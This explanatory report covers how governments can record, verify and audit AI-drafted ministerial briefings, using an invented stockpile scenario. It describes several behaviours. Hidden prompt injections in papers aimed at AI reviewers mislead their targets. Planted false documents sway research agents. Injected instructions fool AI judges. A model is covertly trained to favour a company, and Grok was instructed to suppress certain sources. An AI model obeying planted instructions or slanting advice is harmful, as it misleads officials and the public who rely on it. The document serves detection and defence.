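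Three days earlier, NSA (2026), the US agency that helps protect the government's most sensitive networks, had advised their operators to speed up the same move immediately. NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) defines the new methods as algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. They rest on different mathematical problems, so the newly discovered weaknesses don't apply to them.

Decision records are vulnerable to backdated forgery. If someone learns to break a signature algorithm in 2030, they can write a new rationale, date it January 2027 and give it a valid signature. The genuine rationale would also have a valid signature, so a court couldn't tell from the signatures which one the minister wrote.

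The department can prevent this by having an outside service sign the record again before the old algorithm fails. The new signature has to cover both the record and the old signature. A court in 2031 could then reason that the old signature already existed in 2027, when nobody could forge it, and so must be genuine. The service has to repeat this whenever the newest algorithm starts to look weak. One signature on the root of the Merkle tree covers every entry, even if there are a million. SCITT makes this fairly easy, since a service can use a new key and algorithm to issue a fresh receipt for an old statement.

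Re-signing the root works only while the hash function is secure. If the function weakens, the department has to hash the original content again with a stronger one, which it can't do for content it has deleted.

Formats also differ in how they treat old signatures after a key is revoked. In AIREP, revoking a key reduces every record signed with it to the lowest grade, including those signed years earlier. In Figuera's design, a receipt remains valid if the public log received it before the revocation date. Figuera relies on the log's clock because someone who stole the key could put any date on a receipt. Figuera's rule suits decision records better, since courts often examine them long after the department has replaced its keys.

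All four of the 2026 designs sign with algorithms older than the post-quantum standards. The joint statement names no algorithms, so it is unclear from the statement whether any of these designs is affected, but their developers still have good reason to add post-quantum signatures. Those signatures are larger (2,420 bytes for the smallest version of NIST's ML-DSA, compared with 64 for the Ed25519 signatures that three of the designs use), but the difference hardly matters when one signature covers a whole batch.

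Newer algorithms can fail too. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in July 2026 researchers used an AI model to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme not yet in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks AI is getting good at such attacks at a convenient time, because the world is still choosing its new algorithms. Otto (2026) concludes in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that readiness depends on being able to switch algorithms rather than on trusting any one of them.

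Until the department can switch, it can sign each deposit with both an old algorithm and a post-quantum one, so that a forger has to break both. It can also ask the archive to print the latest hash and file the printout, which a forger couldn't change by breaking a signature algorithm.

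## How can anyone prove which model and sources were used?

If a supplier keeps its model's weights secret, nobody outside the company can yet prove that the model produced a particular answer. The best evidence today is a signed statement from the supplier, supported by statistical tests of the service. Sources are easier to prove because the department holds the documents and can show what its software sent to the model. Showing that a document influenced the answer requires further experiments.

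The stockpile record names model D, snapshot of 2 October. The department's software copied that name from a field in the supplier's reply. A hash chain with an outside witness can prove that nobody has changed the entry since, but the entry still shows only what the supplier claimed.

Suppliers can save money by making false claims about how they produced an answer. Song's *FlashProve-Next* (2026) lists several ways, such as running a smaller model, storing the weights at lower precision, dropping part of a long input or reusing an old answer to a similar question. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) adds that a routing service could swap the model to cut costs, or an attacker could alter the text on its way to the customer. A department that buys AI through a reseller therefore has to trust at least two companies.

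| Evidence, weakest first | Whom the reader must trust | Extra cost | Available for closed frontier models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version label | The supplier and any reseller | None | Yes |
| Signed receipt | Whoever signs it | Under a millisecond per answer | If the supplier agrees |
| Statistical test | Whoever runs the reference copy | Often under $1 per test | Partly, mainly to check resellers |
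| Hardware attestation | The chip maker, and whoever inspected the software | About 1–8% of speed if well configured | If the supplier offers it |
| Cryptographic proof | The mathematics and the checking software | Roughly 40–90 times the original computing | No |

The ranking is rough because a statistical test evaluates a service over many requests, while the other kinds of evidence can apply to a single answer.

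### Labels and signed receipts

A version label is good enough for investigating honest mistakes, such as a fault in one release. To create a signed receipt, the supplier's server hashes the complete input and output when it answers, adds the model version and the time, and signs the result with the supplier's private key. Two years later, a court can hash the stored texts and compare the hashes with those in the receipt. If they match, the department can't have altered the briefing. The signature also prevents the supplier from denying that it named model D.

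Song points out that a receipt is a statement by the same party whose cheating the customer wants to detect. A supplier that ran a cheaper model could sign a false receipt as easily as it could send a false label. But the customer would then have a signed false statement, which would be useful if a whistleblower later revealed what the supplier had run.

Receipts work better against resellers. If the model's developer signs the receipt, a reseller can't forge it. The department could also detect a reseller that secretly added its own instructions to the prompt, because the hash of the input wouldn't match the text on the department's file.

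Figuera's proposed receipt format has no required field for the model version, but a supplier could include it in the optional fields. Figuera concedes that services have no reason to issue receipts today. A large government contract could give them a reason.

### Testing whether a service runs the model it names

Most work on this problem starts from *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), which compares a service's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model. The tester sends both the same prompts many times and measures how similar the answers are, for instance by counting the positions at which two answers have the same token. If the service runs the same model, its answers should resemble the copy's answers as much as the copy's answers resemble each other.

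Suppose two answers from the copy match at 40% of positions on average, as do two answers from the service, but an answer from the copy matches one from the service at only 30%. The test adds the similarities within each group and subtracts twice the similarity between the groups: 0.4 + 0.4 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.2. For identical models, the result would be close to 0.

The test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as compressed weights or a hidden watermark when it used 25 prompts and 10 answers to each. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial versions of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta published. Each test cost less than $1.

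A difference doesn't prove fraud, though, because honest services use different temperatures and system prompts, which also change the answers. Fang, Feng and colleagues (*KBF*, 2026) tried the test on services running the right model in six ordinary set-ups, and it raised a false alarm in 29 of 30 trials. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes the opposite failure. A version of the test adjusted to tolerate honest differences could no longer detect a service that replaced 10% of its answers, at least with 200 requests.

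API-TAIL's own method scores how unlikely each answer is under the claimed model. An honest service's settings tend to shift all the scores together, whereas a substitute model produces individual answers that stand out. The method corrects for the common shift and counts the remaining outliers. With 200 requests, it detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases, and false alarms occurred in at most 6.9% of audits of any honest service. In one case it never detected the substitute, which was the previous release of the same model.

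API-TAIL needs the weights of the claimed model, so it can't test closed models. Suppliers of closed models reveal little else a tester could use. According to O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model*, Anthropic has never given customers token probabilities, and OpenAI doesn't give them for its GPT-5 models.

Fang and colleagues found a way to test closed models using only their answers. The tester asks for obscure numbers at the limit of a model's knowledge. The model often gives the same answer every time, even when that answer is wrong, and other models are less likely to give it. To check a reseller, the tester compares its answers with those recorded from the developer's official service.

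This method detected all 155 substitutions of a cheaper or similarly priced model, with no false alarms in 16 control trials. Of 28 real reseller services, 7 gave answers that didn't fit the model they advertised. A test costs about 67 cents even for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But when a reseller switched models for only some requests, the method needed between 15% and 55% of requests to be switched, depending on the models, to detect it 95% of the time.

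Since the developer's own service is the reference, this method can't show what the developer is running. Gao and colleagues suggest a partial remedy: comparing a service with its own earlier answers. The department could record the answers to a set of questions on the day it approves model D, then repeat the questions every week. It would have a good chance of noticing a later change, but not that the supplier had used the wrong model from the start.

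A supplier that recognises the test questions can also cheat by sending those to the real model and everything else to a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines this kind of evasion among other attacks. To make this harder, the department should mix the test questions in with ordinary requests and replace them often.

In the stockpile case, if the supplier replaced one answer in ten during January, even a perfect test couldn't show whether the 14 January briefing was among the replaced answers.

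### Attestation by secure hardware

Some processors can run software in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that the machine's owner can't look into or change. The processor can also sign a statement of which software is running there. For the stockpile briefing, this would work as follows.

1. The chip maker puts a private key in each chip and publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
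2. When the supplier's server starts, the hardware hashes the software that it loads. The software then hashes the weights of model D.
3. The department sends a random number. The chip signs that number, the hashes and an encryption key that the software created inside the sealed area.
4. The department checks the signature and compares the hashes with values that the supplier published earlier.
5. The department encrypts its prompt with the key from step 3, so that only the software in the sealed area can read it.

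The random number stops the supplier from reusing an old statement, and the encryption key stops the supplier from showing the department one machine and answering from another.

A supplier can publish a hash of its weights without revealing them. But a program that hashed model D and then answered with a different model would pass every step above. An independent reviewer therefore has to read the program's code before anyone relies on the published values.

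Attestation has a fairly small effect on speed. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) measured a 4–8% loss of speed on Nvidia's H100 chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found a loss of about 1–3% on the newer B200, though standard software with poor settings lost 30–40%. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that most of the slowdown comes from moving data in and out of the chip, so it is greatest for short inputs and small batches. Attesting the software added no measurable slowdown.

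In October 2025 the TEE.fail attack extracted signing keys from current Intel server chips, using physical access to the server and equipment that cost less than $1,000. A supplier always has physical access to its own machines, so it could extract a key this way and sign any statement it liked. Attestation is therefore better protection against a careless supplier or a dishonest employee than against a company determined to cheat.

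Attestation for a closed model depends on the model's supplier. It also requires suitable chips, and Song notes that the method doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. But developers have other reasons to build such systems. Irregular, a security company, wrote a whitepaper with Anthropic on using the same technology to protect model weights and users' data. A developer that did this would already have much of what it needs to prove a model's identity to customers.

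### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the chip. The supplier first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that ties the supplier to one set of weights and can keep them hidden. After each answer, the supplier's software expresses the whole calculation as equations that connect the committed weights, the prompt and the output. It condenses these equations into a proof, which the reader's software tests at random points that the supplier couldn't predict. A false step in the calculation would almost certainly make a test fail.

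These proofs have become much faster. *DiFR* (2025) cites an earlier system that needed 803 seconds to prove one step of a 13-billion-parameter model. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved a 32-billion-parameter model's calculation for 4,096 tokens (roughly 3,000 words) in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. The proof took 41 to 50 times as long as the original calculation and cost about 6.4 cents.

Anthropic and academic partners built FlashProve, a prototype that works on a much larger open model of 400 billion parameters and keeps the weights hidden. According to *Maverick* (2026), which proposes a check that needs less computation, FlashProve takes 58.8 seconds to prove one token after a 1,024-token prompt and about 21 seconds to verify it. Solberg explains that a proof covers only that one token by default and wouldn't reveal that somebody had cut a reply short.

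A 50-fold overhead rules out proofs for every chatbot conversation, but it would hardly matter if a ministry wanted them for ten briefings a week.

The bigger problem is that the supplier would have to serve its customers a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic. Both systems prove this version because results from ordinary arithmetic vary slightly with rounding. Solberg's version scored 81.8% on a broad knowledge test, against 83.2% for the original. Sable's proofs also leak information about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct them, so Solberg recommends Sable only for open models.

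Song's design lets the supplier run the model as usual and commits the supplier to both the weights and a hidden system prompt. It saves work by checking only a random sample of the calculation. If half the calculation were wrong, 20 random checks would miss the errors about once in a million times. A dishonest supplier could keep generating proofs until one passed, so Song uses 105 checks in each of three groups. Even after 2⁶⁴ attempts, the chance of getting such a calculation past one group would be about 2⁶⁴ × 0.5¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹, less than one in a trillion.

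However, these settings don't guarantee that smaller amounts of cheating will be detected. A supplier could replace 49% of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Lowering the limit to 10% would take 2,073 checks and about 6.6 times as much work. The design is also still slow, needing 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

A checker who has the model's weights can use a much less demanding method. *TopLoc* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the server save a fingerprint of the model's intermediate calculations, which takes up 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 8 kilobytes for a 1,000-token briefing. The checker runs the same text through their own copy of the model and compares the results, allowing for rounding. For a closed model, the supplier would have to let an auditor use the weights to run this check.

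All of this shows only that the committed weights produced the answer. If somebody tampered with the weights before the supplier published the commitment, the proof would still be valid.

### Proving what the search retrieved

The department can do most of this itself. It should keep and hash each original file, and also hash the exact text the software extracted, because a hash of the original alone wouldn't reveal an extraction error.

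A trusted timestamp proves that a file existed by a certain time, much as a transparency service's receipt does. An outside authority adds the time to the file's hash and signs both. The timestamp doesn't prove that the model received the file, so a dishonest official could timestamp three versions of a warehouse inventory and later claim that the model used the most convenient one. Timestamping the complete record, including the list of retrieved documents, is safer.

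The record should also contain the search query, which the software often writes itself from the official's prompt, and the full ranking with scores. The department has to keep a copy of the search index as it stood that day, so that an auditor can repeat the search and check whether the laboratory bulletin comes 17th. Repeating the search provides stronger evidence than re-running a closed model, because the department controls the search software and can preserve all of it.

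To show that a document is genuine, the department also needs a signature from the publisher. C2PA content credentials are one standard for such signatures. The publisher's software writes a statement of who made the file and how they edited it, adds a hash of the content and signs both. A reader's software can then check who signed the file and whether anyone has changed it since.

The signature doesn't prove that the content is true, and a missing signature proves little. Publishers use content credentials mainly for images and video, and many websites strip them from uploaded files. Text extraction also removes them, which is another reason to keep the original. For an ordinary web page, the encrypted connection lets the department's computer check that the page came from the right site, but it leaves no signature that the department could show to a court.

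### Retrieved is not the same as used

The log can prove that the inventory was in the model's input when the model wrote that most of the stock expires in June. But the model might have taken the date from another document, or produced the right date by chance.

A citation check tests whether the cited passage supports the sentence, which is worth doing because citations are often wrong. Liu, Zhang and Liang tested four AI search engines in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) and found that about a quarter of the citations didn't support the sentences they were attached to, though newer tools may do better.

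Even a correct citation can mislead readers about where a sentence came from, because a model may generate the sentence from its training and then attach a document that agrees. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat et al., 2024) found that up to 57% of citations in its experiment didn't reflect real use of the cited document.

In a removal test, the investigator measures a document's influence directly by taking it out and re-running the model. The re-runs with the laboratory bulletin worked the same way, except that they added a document. If the June date appears in 57 of 60 briefings with the inventory and in 3 of 60 without it, the inventory was almost certainly the usual source of that date.

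The test can miss an influence when documents overlap. If the hospital report also mentions June, removing either document alone may change nothing, even though the model relied on both. The investigator would have to try combinations of documents, and twelve documents have 4,096 combinations. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2024) reduces the work by removing random groups of passages and estimating from the results how much each passage contributes. The method uses the model's token probabilities, so if a closed model doesn't provide them, the investigator has to count outcomes over many runs.

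A removal test also describes how the model tends to behave rather than what happened in the single run at 14:21. Its result is only as reliable as the evidence that the supplier is still running model D.

### What a government can put in a contract

A government could already require suppliers to name the exact model version, give notice before changing it and keep old versions available for as long as the department must keep its records. It could also require a signed receipt for every answer, with financial penalties for false receipts. If it buys through a reseller, the model's developer should sign the receipts. The contract should also allow unannounced tests of which model is running, and require the maker of the drafting tool to hand over the complete input and the search ranking. The department can hash and timestamp its sources itself.

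Attestation, cryptographic proofs and an auditor's access to the weights all depend on the supplier's cooperation. A single ministry may be too small a customer to get it, so it makes sense for governments to ask together.

Alternatively, the department can use a model with published weights. It can run the model on attested hardware today, the national audit office can compare the hash of the weights with the published one, and an investigator can repeat the drafting with the same model years later. The drafts may be worse than those of the best closed model, but for a decision as contentious as emptying the antiviral stockpile, these checks probably matter more than better drafts.

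## Can the record reveal after the fact that the adviser was tampered with?

The record can reveal tampering if the tampering changed something the department stored and an investigator has a clean copy to compare it with. Most ways of corrupting advice meet both conditions. The exception that is hardest to detect is a model someone trained to favour certain interests, because every entry in its log is genuine and each briefing looks reasonable.

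### Where someone could corrupt the advice

| Tampering | Field that would show it | Comparison that would expose it | What could stay invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed system prompt | System prompt, in full | The version the department approved | Instructions that other software adds outside the logged prompt |
| Planted or altered source | Retrieved sources, with copies and hashes | The publisher's own copy | A document that was already false when its publisher issued it |
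| Hidden instructions in a document | The exact text the model received, and any tool calls | The page as a person sees it | The instructions themselves, if the record kept only a link |
| Substituted model | Model version and any signed receipt | Statistical tests against a reference copy | A swap that affected a single answer |
| Model trained to favour someone | None | Many briefings, against those of other models | A slant that the other models share |
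| Edits after the output | Raw output and human edits | The signed briefing against the raw output | Why the editor made the change |

Hidden instructions work because a model can read text that an official can't see, such as a sentence in white letters on a white page. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) cites a newspaper investigation which found that researchers from 14 universities had hidden such instructions in their papers to get positive reviews from AI reviewers. An investigator may see nothing wrong in the stored file, but will find the instruction in the extracted text.

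*Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) points out that when a citation in an AI-written report doesn't open, the reader can't tell whether the model made it up, somebody deleted the page, or the page showed the software different content. A reviewer with stored copies of what the software retrieved can also tell which of these happened.

The log shows what a person edited but not their motive. Official B may have shortened the passage on the forecast's uncertainty to save space, or to make release look safer. If other records show that Official B cut such passages only from briefings that recommend release, someone should ask why.

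### The stockpile case with one altered source

Suppose the hospital admissions report of 12 January came from a national health institute, and someone with access to the department's file store changed weekly admissions from 1,900 to 4,900 before the search tool read the file. All the figures in this example are invented. The log is accurate because it records what the model received.

The investigator first compares the hash of the institute's copy, 5d20, with the hash in the record, a81f. The mismatch doesn't prove tampering, since the hash would also change if the institute had corrected a typing mistake. The investigator therefore compares the two texts, finds the changed figure and asks the institute whether it ever published 4,900.

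Next the investigator runs model D again. It recommends full release in 56 of 60 new briefings with the stored report, and in only 5 without it. But removing the report also removes accurate evidence about admissions, so the investigator runs a third batch with the institute's genuine copy. Model D then recommends full release in 8 of 60 briefings, which shows that the altered figure had reversed the recommendation.

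A search of the department's other records for a81f then finds nine more briefings that used the altered report. The search also helps date the change. If a briefing at 16:10 on 12 January used the genuine version and one at 09:25 the next morning used the altered version, someone replaced the file between those times. The file store's access log may show who did it.

The search should use a dedicated hash field. In a test on invented incidents, Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for one safety check in an agent's log. A plain text search returned 79 entries, of which one was relevant, while a search of structured fields returned only the relevant entry.

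Even an exact search misses copies. An official may have saved one of the nine briefings in the department's files, where the search tool later found it and passed the false figure on. An assistant can also spread planted text by rewriting it into new memory entries, so that the original is no longer the only source to trace. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a test of attacks on AI memory, tracks this spread. The investigator therefore has to follow the links from each affected briefing to everything derived from it.

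The minister's written reasons help to show whether the tampering mattered. The minister wrote that the call from two hospital directors counted for more than the forecast, so the minister might have released the drug anyway. If someone had instead altered the expiry date in the warehouse inventory, the damage would probably have been greater, because the minister's argument against a half release depends on that date.

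One document could realistically do this. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, gave AI research agents 100 tasks and added false but credible-looking documents to the material the agents could search. No report endorsed the false conclusion without such a document, but an average of 54.7% did when one was present. The document's position in the search results made little difference, and adding more false documents had limited effect.

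The researchers had kept only documents that five models, each with a search tool, all judged false. Agents running on three of those models then adopted the false conclusions. Models may be better at spotting a false document when checking it is their only task, so a department could have a model check each important source separately before drafting begins. Zhu and colleagues found that extra checking instructions and a claim-by-claim review of the finished report both helped, but neither removed the problem.

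### Tracing a bad answer to its source

In the stockpile example, the investigator already suspected one report. More often, an investigator knows only that an answer is wrong and has to find the text that caused it. Researchers test tracing methods by planting false texts in a document collection and counting how many each method finds.

One approach applies the removal test to smaller and smaller pieces of text. Cui and Liu (2026), in *Needle-in-RAG*, save the exact prompt, blank out one retrieved passage at a time and run the model again. They find the passage whose removal most weakens the wrong answer, then repeat the test on its sentences and then its phrases. In their example, a model answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the method narrows the cause from three passages to part of one sentence.

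Cui and Liu score the method from 0 to 1, where 1 means it marked exactly the planted characters. Its average scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 on one set of questions, depending on the type of attack, and from 0.69 to 0.96 on a harder set. Earlier methods that flag whole passages scored no more than 0.14 on the first set. The extra precision lets a department delete one false sentence from an otherwise sound document.

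*Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that checks more than the passages the model received, because other planted texts may rank lower in the search results. The method works down the ranking in batches and tests whether each batch reproduces the wrong answer. It then scores every text on how well it matches the question and how strongly it pushes a model towards that answer. On two sets of questions, it classified 97–100% of the texts correctly, in about two seconds per question.

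The same tests included an older method that uses an AI judge to identify the planted texts. It missed between 54% and 87% of them in four types of attack because instructions inside the texts misled the judge.

A department that rents a closed model can still use some of these methods. Cui and Liu's method only requires sending prompts to the model. Zhang and colleagues measure influence with a small open model as a stand-in. On one set of questions, accuracy stayed at 97% or higher even when the stand-in had only half a billion parameters. Wang and colleagues use a model's attention weights, which are internal numbers that indicate how much each part of the input affects the next word. For closed models, they suggest using an open stand-in. In one test, 95% of the texts their method flagged were malicious, and it found 95% of the malicious texts. A leading earlier method scored 80% on both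 measures and took ten times as long.

Hidden instructions are harder to trace when an AI agent takes many steps, since it may continue with the user's task before acting on them. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looks for tool calls that the user's request doesn't explain, then follows them back to the page that contained the instruction. In logs with 9,000 ordinary tool calls mixed in, it found the source 94% of the time. However, it covers only attacks that lead to a tool call, so it might miss an instruction that merely made the briefing more favourable to release.

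Any method also depends on what the log contains. Cai, Kim and Liu (2026), in *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents*, describe an AI research tool that wrote a report with incorrect information about Nvidia's share price. An analyst could use its log to rule out a made-up answer and manipulated web pages, which left the tool's own document collection as the source of the error. But the log didn't show which step had loaded the bad file, so the analyst still had 1,518 places in the program to consider. The researchers' software, which analyses the program's code, found the right place in all eight incidents they tested. The stockpile record avoids much of this work because it stores a copy and a hash of every source.

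All of these methods start with an answer or action that somebody already suspects. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to work without that suspicion, by looking for influential words that recur across the retrieved documents. With balanced settings, it detected 88% of attacks and raised false alarms on 13% of clean searches. False alarms rose to 39% in a small test where several honest sources supported the same answer, as is common in a well-researched briefing. These settings also require a phrase to recur in at least four of five documents, so the method would miss a single altered admissions report.

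Most of this accuracy comes from short questions with one correct answer, such as who runs a company. Tracing the cause of a judgement, such as whether to release a stockpile, is likely to be harder.

### What the records contributed in the Grok incidents

Three incidents in 2025 involved Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. In February, Grok's instructions were to ignore sources that mentioned Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. An xAI engineering lead blamed a rogue employee, and the company reversed the change when users pointed it out, according to *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’*. According to a statement that Willison highlights, xAI deliberately leaves its prompts unprotected so that users can see them.

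On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt, made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, which it admitted had bypassed its review process. The company could identify when the change was made and which safeguard had failed, but outsiders had to take its word for both, and for the claim that nobody had authorised the change.

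xAI then began to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code and its history. It also promised stricter review and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports. DiResta, who studies online manipulation, thought that publishing the prompts could help or could prove to be "transparency theater", and also called for audit trails for a chatbot's outputs.

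After Grok posted antisemitic remarks in July, xAI published an explanation that quoted an instruction beginning "You tell it like it is". Willison couldn't find that instruction in the published history of Grok's prompts and urged xAI to publish changes automatically instead of by hand. Gruber (2025) concluded that xAI didn't publish all its prompt changes. A department can avoid such gaps if its software saves the full prompt with every run.

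xAI traced the July incident to an update in the software around the model, which was active for 16 hours and made Grok susceptible to extremist posts by users. The model itself was not the cause, according to a copy of the statement on the Dutch web page *groks instructies*. The stockpile record would have missed such an update, because it has no field for the version of the drafting software. It should have one.

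Few suppliers publish enough for a department to make its own comparison. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that Anthropic and xAI published system prompts, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did not for their most advanced systems. In a later post, Willison names only Anthropic. Anthropic's published prompts cover only its chat products. If another company built a drafting tool on Anthropic's models, the department would need that company's prompt.

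People noticed the changes in February and May because Grok's behaviour was public and, in May, also bizarre. A ministerial briefing that leaned slightly towards one option would not attract that kind of attention.

### When the slant is in the model

Suppose someone at the supplier trained model D to favour the company that makes the antiviral. Releasing the stockpile means the government will have to buy more, so the model tends to recommend release when the evidence is closely balanced.

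No check on the single briefing would find anything wrong. The log contains the correct model version, the approved system prompt and twelve genuine documents. Attestation would confirm that model D wrote the text. Removing documents one at a time would not identify any of them as the cause, and Cui and Liu explicitly exclude tampering inside the model from their method. The argument for release is also reasonable, and an honest official might have made it.

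Only a pattern across many briefings could reveal the slant. Because each record contains the complete input, the department can give the same inputs to another supplier's model. Suppose it does this with 200 past questions that affect the company. The two models disagree on 40, and model D takes the company's side in 30 of those. If neither model were slanted, model D would take the company's side in about 20, and 30 or more would occur by chance only about 0.1% of the time.

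This would be good evidence that the models differ, but not that anyone tampered with model D. The other model might be biased against the company, or the two might have learned different habits from different training data. Comparing several models helps, unless they share the same bias.

The investigator can also test model D by swapping the company's name with a competitor's throughout the stored inputs and running them again. If the rest of the evidence is the same, the model should give a drug the same recommendation whichever company's name is attached to it. This test won't work if the model recognises the drug from other details, or if it is biased towards buying more medicine from any company.

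Detecting a small slant takes many records. If a fair model would split close questions evenly, the department would need about 190 of them for an 80% chance of detecting a model that sides with the company 60% of the time, using the usual 5% threshold for significance. It would need about 780 to detect a model that does so 55% of the time. One health department may never have that many, so governments would have to pool their records. A slant that appears only on one rare subject might never show up.

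### How many briefings to audit

Few departments can examine every briefing closely, so most have to audit a sample. Suppose tampering affects 2% of briefings and an audit always catches it. The chance that 50 randomly chosen briefings are all clean is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. Auditing 50 briefings therefore has about a 64% chance of finding at least one that was tampered with, and auditing 150 has about a 95% chance.

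Real audits miss some affected briefings. If an audit catches one with probability *d*, the chance that *n* audits find at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.02*d*)ⁿ.

| Chance that an audit catches an affected briefing | Success with 50 audits | Success with 150 audits | Audits needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 64% | 95% | 149 |
| 50% | 39% | 78% | 299 |
| 10% | 10% | 26% | 1,497 |

When auditors read briefings one at a time, *d* may be close to zero for a slant trained into the model. More audits of that kind would hardly help, so the department also needs to compare briefings with each other.

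False alarms add to the work. If the method that Chen and colleagues propose performed as well on briefings as in their main test, it would flag about 22 out of 150, and someone would have to investigate all of them to find two or three of the three affected.

Random sampling also works best against widespread tampering. A person who wants to change one decision needs to corrupt only one briefing, and if the department audits one in ten at random, the audit will miss it 90% of the time. The department should therefore audit every decision as important as the stockpile decision and sample the rest.

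### Unread logs, and logs as a target

Tampering can go undetected if nobody reads the log. Software can do the routine reading every night by comparing each system prompt with the approved version and each source with the publisher's copy. In the stockpile example, a briefing first used the altered admissions report on the morning of 13 January. A check that night would have raised an alarm before the official asked for the minister's briefing the next afternoon.

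The logs are also worth attacking. They bring together confidential documents, system prompts and ministers' doubts, and an intruder who reads them learns which sources the drafting tool relies on. An intruder may also want to alter the logs, and hash chains can't show whether entries written after the intruder has taken control are true.

Instructions hidden in a source are also in the stored copy, so they could mislead an AI system that a department might use to audit thousands of records, as such instructions misled the AI judge in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. The nightly comparison of hashes doesn't have this weakness, because it never interprets the text.

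## Which AI prompts and outputs must governments already keep and disclose?

Governments must already keep some AI prompts and outputs, mainly those that officials relied on in their work and saved in an official system. They must often disclose these records on request. The records rules of the United States, Britain and Australia don't specifically require anyone to write down why they accepted an AI's advice. Without a special decision record, an investigator has only whatever records happen to have been kept.

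These rules impose three separate duties. A duty to create a record requires an official to write down something that would otherwise go unrecorded, such as the reasons for releasing the stockpile. A duty to keep a record stops the department from destroying it too early. A duty to disclose lets outsiders read it. A department can meet one duty and still leave outsiders with nothing to read, because it can't disclose a prompt it has lawfully deleted or keep reasons that nobody wrote down.

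### What US agencies must keep

The Federal Records Act requires agencies to make and preserve records that adequately document their decisions, among other things. The Freedom of Information Act covers disclosure. On 21 August 2026, the government's acting chief records officer sent agencies memorandum AC 11.2026 with the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (Fischer, 2026). The guidance covers only the Federal Records Act, not privacy, security or the preservation of evidence for lawsuits.

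Under the guidance, using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record. Material is a record only if the agency made or received it in connection with public business and preserved it, or has good reason to, as evidence of the agency's activities or for the information it contains.

To apply these tests, the National Archives tells agencies to consider whether they used the material in official business, relied on it to make a decision, circulated it, integrated it into their systems, controlled it, or need it for business or legal reasons. The guidance doesn't rank these factors, and each agency judges its own material.

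The word "received" matters most for chatbots. If a provider such as OpenAI merely stores an answer, the agency may not have received it until somebody captures it in an agency system, for example by downloading it, and uses it for official purposes. Two officials could ask the same question about the stockpile and have different recordkeeping duties because only one pasted the answer into a file. It is harder to argue that the agency didn't "make" the prompt, since an employee typed it. But the National Archives' list of likely records includes only prompts that staff saved in an agency system and then circulated or used for official purposes.

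The guidance treats logs similarly. In one scenario, an employee switches on a log of her AI queries in case she needs them for a white paper. She then changes the paper's subject and never uses or shares the results, so they are probably not records. In another, a security department captures the log of an employee's AI use to investigate possible misconduct, and the log becomes a record.

A log may therefore not count as a record until somebody is suspicious. Agencies can delete non-records without an approved schedule (the rules that set how long agencies keep each type of record), so a log from January may be gone by the time an investigator becomes suspicious in March.

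Agencies can also quickly destroy some material that does qualify as a record. A transitory record is one they need for less than 180 days and not for legal or financial obligations. An intermediary record is one used to create a later record, and the guidance allows an agency to destroy it once the later record exists. Otherwise the retention schedule for the finished product applies, so an AI-written email follows the rules for emails.

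### The stockpile briefing as a US record

Suppose a US health agency had produced the stockpile briefing, with a secretary in place of the minister. Official A typed both prompts into a tool on the supplier's servers, copied the second draft into the agency's files and sent it to Official B. The table applies the guidance to the resulting material.

| Material | Likely status | What the agency could do with it |
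|---|---|---|
| Signed briefing | Record | Keep it for as long as the schedule for such briefings requires |
| Abandoned prompt, and the draft with three options | Probably not records, because nobody used or circulated them | Delete them at any time |
| Prompt that led to the briefing | Record if Official A saved it in an agency system, doubtful if only the supplier has it | Delete it once the briefing exists, if it counts as intermediary |
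| Second draft, before the edits | Record, because Official A circulated it | The same |
| Search ranking, with the laboratory bulletin 17th | Probably not a record while it sits unused in the tool's log | Delete it at any time |
| The agency's own source documents | Records in their own right | Keep them under their own schedules, without noting that the model used them |
| The secretary's written reasons | Record, if the secretary writes any | Keep them with the decision |

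An investigator would find the signed briefing and probably the warehouse inventory. No record would show that the tool had suggested a half release, or that its search had found the bulletin on drug resistance and left it out. If the agency also destroyed the second draft, nobody could see that Official B had cut the passage on uncertainty.

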